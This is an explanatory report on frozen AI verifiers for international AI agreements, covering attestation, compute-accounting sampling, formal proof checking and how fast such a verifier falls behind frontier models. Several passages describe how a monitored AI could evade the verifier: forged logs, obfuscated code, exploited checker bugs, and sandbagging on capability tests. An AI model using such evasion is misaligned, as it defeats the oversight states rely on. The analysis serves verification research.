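# How Quickly a Frozen AI Verifier Falls Behind the Systems It Monitors, and How Often to Update It

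## What is a frozen AI verifier, and why would rivals agree to freeze one?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Agreements about advanced AI would need it too. If two states promised each other to train no AI model above a certain size, the evidence of compliance would be in their data centres: logs of what the chips computed, the code of training runs, and messages between engineers. Neither state would open these files to the other, because they also contain commercial and military secrets. The two states could instead use an AI system as an intermediary. They would jointly inspect it, install it where the evidence is, give it access to everything relevant, and let it report only whether each state is complying.

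A *frozen verifier* is an intermediary of this kind, an AI system that checks compliance with an agreement and does not change after both parties finish inspecting it. Its weights (the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour), instructions, tools and decision thresholds all stay the same. The AI systems it monitors continue to change. The most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, released or not, are called *frontier systems*.

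### A model as the trusted third party

Parties who want a joint answer from secret inputs have traditionally either given the secrets to someone they all trust or used cryptography. The textbook case for cryptography is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without disclosing their wealth. More generally, parties P₁ to Pₙ hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want to learn y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) and nothing else. Cryptographic protocols can do this if someone can write F as a circuit of logical operations. A small circuit can compare two numbers, but nobody knows how to write one that determines whether a set of messages describes a forbidden training run.

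*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a machine learning model compute F instead. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its prompt (the written instruction), the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may produce. One of the paper's examples is close to treaty verification. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores user data insecurely, and the company wants to keep its code private. Both approve a prompt, and the model gets read-only access to the code and the database and can output only "YES" or "NO".

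Much of the protection comes from limiting the verifier's possible answers. An answer chosen from *k* possible messages reveals at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit and a score from 1 to 10 at most about 3.3 bits. A party that could ask a thousand well-chosen questions would still learn a good deal, so the agreement has to fix the questions as well as the form of the answers.

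Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements for trusting a model in this role. First, it must retain no state, meaning that it cannot learn or remember anything from the data, so nothing can leak later and no case can influence a later one. Second, the flow of information must be explicit and fixed, and users must be able to verify that the agreed model and prompt are the ones running. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable, meaning that it does the task well enough and in the way all parties expect. The researchers considered all three only partly achievable in 2025.

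The paper's own small experiment shows why capability belongs on the list. It gave the now-old Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random graphs and asked whether a proposed colouring of each was valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. The model was right 35% of the time. It recognised only 14% of the valid colourings, although 83% of the colourings it accepted were valid. Current models are far stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to their accuracy, but even a verifier that leaks nothing can return a wrong verdict.

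A more ambitious design lets the intermediary take some initiative. Two organisations jointly engage an AI auditor and write down the questions it should answer. The auditor goes through all of one side's data, requests items that seem to be missing, and reports its conclusions, along with an estimate of how complete its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Both sides get the report, and the operator then deletes the data. This auditor could catch things that a yes-or-no filter would miss, but its fuller report can also reveal more. The design is also much harder technically, because a party with something to hide may give the auditor fake files.

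### What the parties freeze, and how each side checks

A verifier's verdict depends on more than the model's weights. The same model may apply a different rule under a different prompt. The verdict also depends on the programs the model can call, such as a database search or a code interpreter. If one of these tools uses a live website, the verifier changes whenever the website does, so a frozen verifier has to include its own reference material. Thresholds are the easiest part to overlook. If the model assigns a violation a probability of 0.7, the verdict is "violation" with a threshold of 0.5 and "compliant" with a threshold of 0.9, even though the weights are identical. The hardware matters too, because a doctored chip could run other weights or copy the evidence out.

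The parties can use cryptographic hashes to detect changes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and altering a single weight produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. At the end of the joint inspection, both states compute the hash of every file and take the results home. Either state can later compare hashes to confirm that the verifier is the same, without inspecting it again.

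The host could still show the right file and run another. *Trusted execution environments* address this. They are sealed regions of a processor whose memory outside software can neither read nor alter, and the chip can issue a signed statement, an *attestation*, of what it has loaded there:

σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

The chip signs with a secret key that the hardware protects. The nonce is a random number that the checking party changes each time, so the host cannot replay an old attestation.

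Duddu and He (2026) built a working prototype of Shumailov and colleagues' idea, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. The chip attests the weights, then a hash of each input, which keeps the content hidden, and then a bundle of prompt, input, model and output. A party that checks the bundle knows that this model produced this verdict from this prompt and this evidence.

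The experiments used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The models had to answer questions about a confidential document, find what several secret lists have in common, and search a private database. Hashing the weights was a one-time step that took about a minute, and the hardware attestations added less than 0.2% to the running time. Preventing leaks was harder. When asked questions designed to extract secrets, the unprotected models disclosed protected details word for word in 49 to 100% of their outputs, depending on the model and task. Extra training, combined with a second model that screened every output, reduced this to 4% or less.

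That is good evidence that two parties can establish which model ran on which data with few resources, but weak evidence about treaty checks, which nobody has tried on such a system. The test documents were public benchmark passages. Each database search reads every record so that the host cannot infer from the access pattern which ones mattered. At two to three seconds a record, one pass over 100,000 records would take two to four days. Duddu and He call anything larger prohibitive, and a frontier developer's logs would contain far more records.

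Rival states would also find it harder than companies do to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He name Intel and Nvidia, both American, so China would be relying on keys made by firms under its rival's jurisdiction. As a thought experiment, Shumailov and colleagues described a chip that might ease this problem, with a single open model built into its hardware. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, enclose it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off after use to wipe its memory.

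A matching hash shows only that the verifier is the one both sides inspected, so any hidden flaw the inspection missed is still there.

### Where governments stand

No two states are publicly known to use a verifier of this kind. The most relevant diplomacy is between the United States and China, and it has not reached verification. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue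 amid AI tensions*, 2026).

It is unclear whether that November round took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue gets under way"). Three days before that date, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, still listed the meeting as scheduled for that month.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written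 statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

An incident channel carries only what each government decides to report, so it is not a form of verification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A frozen verifier between the two countries is therefore preparation for an agreement that does not exist. Commercial audits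 seem a more likely first use, because a wrong verdict would cost money but not threaten national security.

### The case for freezing

Joint inspection is expensive, and its results apply only to the version of the verifier that the parties inspected. Each side will have run its own tests on that version, searched it for hidden behaviour and tried to fool it. Those findings describe the verifier in service, and both sides know it equally well, until someone retrains it.

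Freezing also makes tampering easy to recognise. The verifier has to be near the evidence, on somebody's territory, and the host has the most to gain from making a small change to the verifier. If no changes are allowed, any hash mismatch is a breach, and the parties don't have to judge the content of each change to decide whether it was an innocent repair, as they would if changes were permitted.

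Freezing the verifier also lets the parties build up a track record for it. If they regularly slip in test cases whose answers they know, and the verifier gets *n* of them right in a row, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on cases of that kind is below roughly 3/*n*. For example, 300 correct verdicts in a row put the rate under 1%. Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero when the weights change.

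This last argument is limited to "cases of that kind", because three hundred successes are evidence about the next case only if it resembles the earlier ones. When it doesn't, a frozen verifier is at a disadvantage, because it retains no state and so cannot learn from its own work. If a party tries a trick in March and repeats it in September, the verifier has no memory of the first attempt unless the agreement allows records of past cases among its inputs.

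### Plutonium does not improve

Radiation detectors do not have this difficulty. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and emits gamma rays of the same energies whoever produced it. A cheater can build thicker shielding but cannot change those energies, so a detector that works today will work in thirty years if someone maintains the electronics. That helped nuclear arms control function with instruments that both sides had approved in advance.

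AI developers, by contrast, release more capable systems several times a year, so a verifier that two states froze last year has to judge the work of systems trained this year. Freezing helps meet two of the three requirements, the absence of retained state and the fixed flow of information, but it lets the third, capability, erode. The verifier performs exactly as it did on the day of the inspection while its task grows harder. The *capability gap* is the difference in measured ability between the frontier system and the verifier that monitors it.

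How much the gap matters depends on what the verifier monitors. It may monitor an AI system, reading the code that a frontier system has written or its *chain of thought* (the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts) to judge whether the system is, for example, hiding sabotage. In that case, the monitored system improves while the verifier does not. Or the verifier may monitor the developer, checking chip inventories, computing logs and staff messages to see whether the company has trained a larger model than the agreement allows. The gap matters less here, because adding up chip-hours does not become harder as models improve, and managers do not get much better at deception from one year to the next. But a developer that intends to cheat can have its newest system forge the logs, and the verifier must then detect a frontier system's forgeries to check on the company.

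## Which of the verifier's tasks require it to keep up with the frontier?

A frontier system's skill at forging logs matters only if the verifier has to judge whether a log looks genuine. If the verifier can repeat the computation that the log describes, it can just check whether the results match, however convincing the log looks. The verifier's tasks differ a lot in this respect, so it makes sense to sort them by how much harder each becomes as the monitored systems improve.

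In a *fixed-rule check*, a procedure that the parties wrote in advance determines the answer. Comparing two hashes, for example, hardly needs an AI system, since the verifier only runs an ordinary program that the parties froze along with it. *Bounded judgement* requires some interpretation, but the verifier has a definite claim to test, such as an operator's statement of what a piece of training code does. *Open-ended judgement* has no such reference point. Nobody can give the verifier a description of what honest conduct by an AI system would look like in every situation.

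| Task | Type | How a stronger opponent could make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a file's hash with the agreed one | Fixed rule | Only by breaking the hash function |
| Add up chip-hours | Fixed rule | By doing declared work faster than the verifier thinks possible |
| Re-run a sample of workloads | Fixed rule | By designing work that passes the re-run and conceals something else |
| Check a formal proof | Fixed rule | By finding a bug in the checking program |
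| Decide whether training code matches its declaration | Bounded judgement | By disguising what the code does |
| Decide whether a system is honest and within its limits | Open-ended judgement | By hiding its aims in work that the verifier cannot follow |

### Re-running a sample of the work

The best-developed fixed-rule check for AI agreements is *compute accounting*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. The operator of a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. The verifier confirms that the registry is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. One way to confirm the registry is to repeat part of the work in a second data centre that both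 sides trust. In outline, this takes four steps:

1. The operator commits to its records. For every workload it saves the code, the data, the random numbers and the model's weights at regular intervals, and it gives the verifier a hash of each record, so that it cannot rewrite the records later.
2. The verifier picks a sample at random. The operator must not be able to predict the choice, so the random numbers have to come from a source that it does not control.
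3. The operator hands over the chosen records. The trusted data centre loads the weights from the start of a segment and repeats the computation.
4. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the ones that the operator saved at the end of the segment.

Two honest runs can differ slightly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. The parties therefore need to agree on a tolerance or use software that keeps the order the same.

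If a share *f* of the workloads is illicit and the verifier re-runs *n* of them, the probability of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance that every sample misses is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier catches the operator about 95% of the time. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* samples. This number does not depend on how capable the operator's AI is, as long as the AI cannot predict the sample or fool the re-run.

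The verifier should sample by chip-hours, since a cheater could otherwise hide one large workload among thousands of small ones. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In 90 days they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, which the parties divide into 21,600 segments of 1,000 chip-hours. Re-running 300 segments repeats 1.4% of the work and would occupy about 140 chips for the same 90 days.

Detecting large violations takes far fewer samples. One example is a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of that size would use about 7 million chip-hours, almost a third of the data centre's capacity. Eight random samples would detect it with 95% probability.

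This assumes that re-running an illicit segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes it only with probability *d*, the chance of catching a violation becomes 1 − (1 − *df*)ⁿ. When *d* is 0.5, 300 samples catch a 1% violation 78% of the time. When *d* is zero, sampling never catches it, however large the sample. The owner of a stronger AI can use it to lower *d*, but not to change *n*.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat this as unsolved in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They call for tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, and for better estimates of how efficiently a given workload could run. These estimates matter because an operator might declare slow code and secretly run a faster version that produces identical weights. The re-run would match, and the operator would have spare chip-hours. If the secret version took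 20% less time on all the declared work in the example, it would free roughly 4 million chip-hours, more than half of what the forbidden run needs. A frontier system may find speed-ups that a frozen verifier does not account for, so even this check is not completely independent of the capability gap. Power meters on the chips would help, because extra work uses extra electricity.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

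Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking a finished one. Computer scientists have found similar asymmetries when the checker is far weaker than the party it checks and cannot trust that party. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks random questions to avoid being fooled.

Suppose an expert claims that two wines taste different, but a sceptic cannot taste any difference. The sceptic tosses a coin out of the expert's sight, pours from one bottle or the other, and asks which it was. If the wines are the same, the expert can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The sceptic can therefore be convinced without learning anything about wine.

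Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast verifier can check a wide class of claims through such questioning, including many that it could not settle by itself. But the claims must be mathematically precise. Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge is an attempt to extend the idea to claims in ordinary language.

Formal proofs are simpler still, because the checker doesn't need to ask any questions. Every step applies one of a small number of logical rules, and a program can confirm each step without understanding the overall argument. The programming language Lean, which dates from the early 2010s, does this with a small piece of code called the *kernel*, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a student or a frontier system wrote it.

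OpenAI provided a large test of this in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. One of these results restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and the positions of those zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines. A mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proof can learn what the model proved by reading only those nine lines.

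More than half of the main results had no formal proof, so mathematicians had to check them by reading. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

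Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the AI-generated mathematical results that OpenAI published to be right or repairable, but he thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, late November 2026). A frozen verifier that had to read such informal arguments would be in the same position as mathematicians like Sutherland, and it would fall further behind with every new model.

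An even more extreme case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. One of the independent checking programs took about 28 minutes and another about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news summary.

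The kernel is still software, and Lean has had bugs, so a strong system with a reason to cheat could look for one. The mathematicians therefore used several checkers written in different languages, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). States could take the same precautions. But Alpöge wanted people to check his work, so the episode is weaker evidence about a prover trying to deceive the checker.

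### Someone has to state the right theorem

The kernel can check that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

In September, OpenAI presented a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, just not the one in the paper. With a similar mismatch in a treaty, the verifier could certify a different promise from the one the parties signed.

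The Riemann Hypothesis was easier in this respect because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Treaty parties could likewise agree on the formal statements first, freeze them with the checker, and then accept proofs from any system, however capable.

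The monitored party would then have to do the hard part. This is reasonable, because strong systems can increasingly write formal proofs of their own work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model itself formalised every argument for an earlier set of results. Baker and colleagues point out that the agreement can define an operator's refusal to provide the evidence as a violation.

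Outside pure mathematics, engineers use formal verification to confirm that chip designs work, and researchers in France have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). States might, for instance, ask for a proof that the logging software in a data centre records every job. But while the law defines the quantities in a benefits formula, most of what states would want to know about an AI system has no formal statement. The exceptions include "this program turns these weights into those weights" and, once the parties agree on what counts as an operation, "this run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations". Nobody knows how to write "this model would not help its developer deceive inspectors" as a theorem, so a kernel cannot yet check a proof of it.

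### Rules that do not require judging a model's behaviour

A useful agreement can consist largely of rules that a verifier can check without deciding whether a model is honest. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts. For computing that the operator declares, the verifier must check that models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. It must also check that no computing went undeclared, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Within this scheme, the verifier can enforce a limit on the number of training operations without judging a model's behaviour. The same is true of a rule that a developer must run specified tests before releasing a model widely, as long as the verifier only has to confirm that the developer ran them.

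Scher and Thiergart discussed three goals. The first is to locate AI chips, which inspectors could start on immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. The second is to show that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. The third is to authenticate evaluations by confirming that the developer tested the right model and not a tamer substitute. Inspectors can do part of this by comparing hashes, but authentication doesn't show whether the evaluation measures anything useful. Scher and Thiergart considered the science of evaluations too immature to settle that for many important properties.

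Both teams think that states could eventually verify such rules, but neither claims that the tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches in their report still needed years of research. A year later, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around the technical methods until there was substantial progress.

Undeclared sites are a problem for any verifier, however capable, because a secret data centre submits no records to sample. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for hidden buildings. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as sources of evidence. A verifier can use fixed rules to compare serial numbers with a factory's shipping list, but not to assess a whistleblower's account.

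### How better algorithms erode a compute threshold

A limit on training operations has another weakness, which appears even if the verifier never makes a mistake. States don't care about operations as such. They care about what a model can do, and the number of operations is a stand-in for that. As researchers find more efficient training methods, a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

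C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

after *t* years. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification for this reason.

As an illustration, if the computation needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, a developer could then train that model openly at a ninth of the limit, and the verifier would correctly report compliance.

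The same progress undermines the argument from leftover chip-hours. Suppose the verifier can account for 97% of the capacity in the earlier example. The remaining 3% is about 9 × 10²³ operations per quarter, less than a tenth of the limit. After a little over two years of threefold annual progress, one quarter's unaccounted-for operations would be enough to train a model that needs the full 10²⁵ today. An operator that continued a secret run from one quarter to the next would be able to train such a model sooner.

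Lowering the limit would fix this, but making the verifier cleverer would not. The parties could write a falling limit into the agreement, and a verifier with a reliable clock could apply it without being reconfigured. Sampling would remain practical, since a limit nine times lower in the example raises the number of samples needed for 95% confidence from eight to a little over eighty. Coverage is the more serious problem, because smaller runs fit into smaller data centres, and several sites can share one run. Scher and Thiergart already think that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small facilities, since sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. The parties would also have to predict the rate of progress. If their estimate is too low, the limit stops protecting them, and if it is too high, the limit bans harmless work.

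Some progress may also bypass the limit, because developers can improve a model after its main training run or let it compute for longer when it answers. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover both.

### Tasks that call for judgement

A computation can be reproducible and still be forbidden. The re-run may confirm that certain code turned certain data into certain weights, but the verifier must then decide whether this was, say, the speech-recognition model that the operator declared. Here the verifier's ability starts to matter, because a stronger programmer can write code whose purpose is harder to recognise. Baker and colleagues list deliberate obfuscation among the open problems. The verifier can still run the code on test inputs, measure what the resulting model does and compare that with the declaration. The agreement could also require code in a form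 that the verifier understands and treat everything else as non-compliant. This would keep the task within the verifier's reach, but honest developers would face slower programs and false alarms, and these burdens would grow as their methods moved further from what the verifier knows.

A physical restriction can sometimes replace the verifier's judgement. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, while a word of text takes a few bytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer users' questions but cannot usefully join a large training run, and a frozen verifier only has to check the cables and the traffic. Training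 methods that need less communication would weaken this restriction, though.

No comparable substitute exists for open-ended judgement. A rule might require a model to score below a certain level on a test of dangerous capabilities. Running and scoring the test is a fixed-rule check, but a model that recognises the test may deliberately do badly, and the verifier then has to work out what the model could have done if it had tried. Scher and Thiergart also consider designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but possibly extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A verifier that has to judge whether such a system really follows its principles needs evidence, which the more capable system may be trying to hide.

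## How fast does the gap open?

On tasks that require judgement, a frozen verifier falls behind as fast as frontier models improve. The best-known measures of AI progress give a rough idea of how quickly the gap widens, because they show how fast general ability grows. But they don't test the skills that matter most here, such as hiding or finding sabotage in a code change.

### A single score from many benchmarks

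A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) in October 2025 to address this problem. The index combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. It also estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

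The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so 20 points is roughly the gap between a leading model and one released fourteen months later.

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch fit gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167 in September 2026, the best score rose by about 16 points a year. A rate of 15 points a year is therefore a reasonable middle value.

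The index is too imprecise to show what happens over a few months. Three months of progress at 15 points a year is 3.75 points, but Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, is 6 points wide (153.7 to 159.7). A single score also doesn't show which abilities improved. A model could gain ten points mainly through better mathematics and be no better at deceiving a verifier.

### The length of task a model can complete

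METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on each task and ran the models on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

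If the horizon doubles every *T* months, then *s* months after the freeze the frontier's horizon exceeds the verifier's by a factor of

2^(s/T)

Estimates of *T* differ a lot. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a new test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On this suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction was at most 20%, which would lengthen the 89-day estimate by only a few days.

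The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks, and its February progress report called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of new measurements, has warned since May that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just reached "at least 16 hours" when the warning appeared. METR also measures some models late and skips others, so the trend is least certain for the newest systems.

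In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results for public models in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The models did worse when a task required judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

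If models improve more slowly at judgement than at coding, a frontier system's ability to write deceptive code may grow faster than any verifier's ability to judge conduct. Replacing the verifier with a newer model would then help less with open-ended judgement than the index suggests.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less when comparing a frozen verifier with newer models, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. The doubling time itself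 could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A verifier frozen today would already be well past that range, so each further doubling should represent a more similar amount of progress, at least up to the length of the longest tasks in the data.

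### Cyber tasks

AISI's tests of how well models can attack computer systems on their own are narrower but more relevant to a verifier, because a frontier system that can break into a network might also be able to alter the logs or tools the verifier relies on. Models' results on these tests in 2026 were above the trend since 2024.

OpenAI's risk ratings have risen too. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company rates both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as "critical" in cybersecurity. But a test that rewards a model for getting into a system does not show whether the model can stay there unnoticed. Cyber results are therefore better evidence about threats to the verifier's equipment than about the verifier's ability to read a suspicious chain of thought.

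### How large the gap becomes

The table below extrapolates these rates, assuming the verifier was as capable as the best frontier system when the parties froze it. The last three columns show the frontier's time horizon as a multiple of the verifier's.

| Time since freezing | ECI gap at 15 points a year | Horizon ratio, doubling every 89 days | Horizon ratio, doubling every 4 months | Horizon ratio, doubling every 196 days |
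|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 points | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 15 points | 17 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | 30 points | 295 | 64 | 13 |

The fastest and slowest horizon estimates differ by a factor of about two after six months and more than twenty after two years, so the last row does little more than compound the estimated growth rates. Even the middle estimate would raise a 16-hour horizon to 1,024 hours after two years, which is about half a year of full-time work. The parties can plan six months ahead without settling which rate is right, but not two years ahead.

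### A verifier frozen in August 2025

Suppose two states had chosen GPT-5 as their verifier when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, then spent six months inspecting and approving it. This *certification delay* counts towards the verifier's age because the frontier keeps advancing during the inspection. The next table shows the actual gap, calculated from Epoch's scores, and the gap that a steady 15 points a year would have produced.

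| Date | New highest-scoring model | ECI | Actual gap | Gap at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 17 | 16.1 |

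The verifier would have entered service in early February 2026, already 6.2 points behind. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, was 5 points ahead of it. Seven months later the gap was 17 points, almost three times as large. METR's figures for the first six months are similar. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, 3.4 times as long. That increase lies between the 89-day and four-month columns of the first table.

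The steady rate is never off by more than 1.3 points. Epoch estimated 15 points a year from data up to December 2025, so the 2026 rows are a fair but short test of that estimate. The gap grows in jumps. It barely changed between late April and early June, and then GPT-6 Astra added 4.5 points at once.

In November the verifier would also have had to monitor GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on the 9th in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

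The general rule follows directly. Let *r* be the rate at which the frontier advances, *D* the certification delay and *t* the time in service. The frontier has advanced for *D* + *t* since the freeze, so

gap on the first day of service = rD

gap after a time t in service = r(D + t)

If *r* is 15 points a year and *D* is six months, the gap is 7.5 points on the verifier's first day of service and 15 points six months later. With a four-month doubling time *T*, the horizon ratio, 2^((D + t)/T), is 2.8 on the first day and 8 six months later. Shortening certification by a month narrows the gap as much as retiring the verifier a month earlier.

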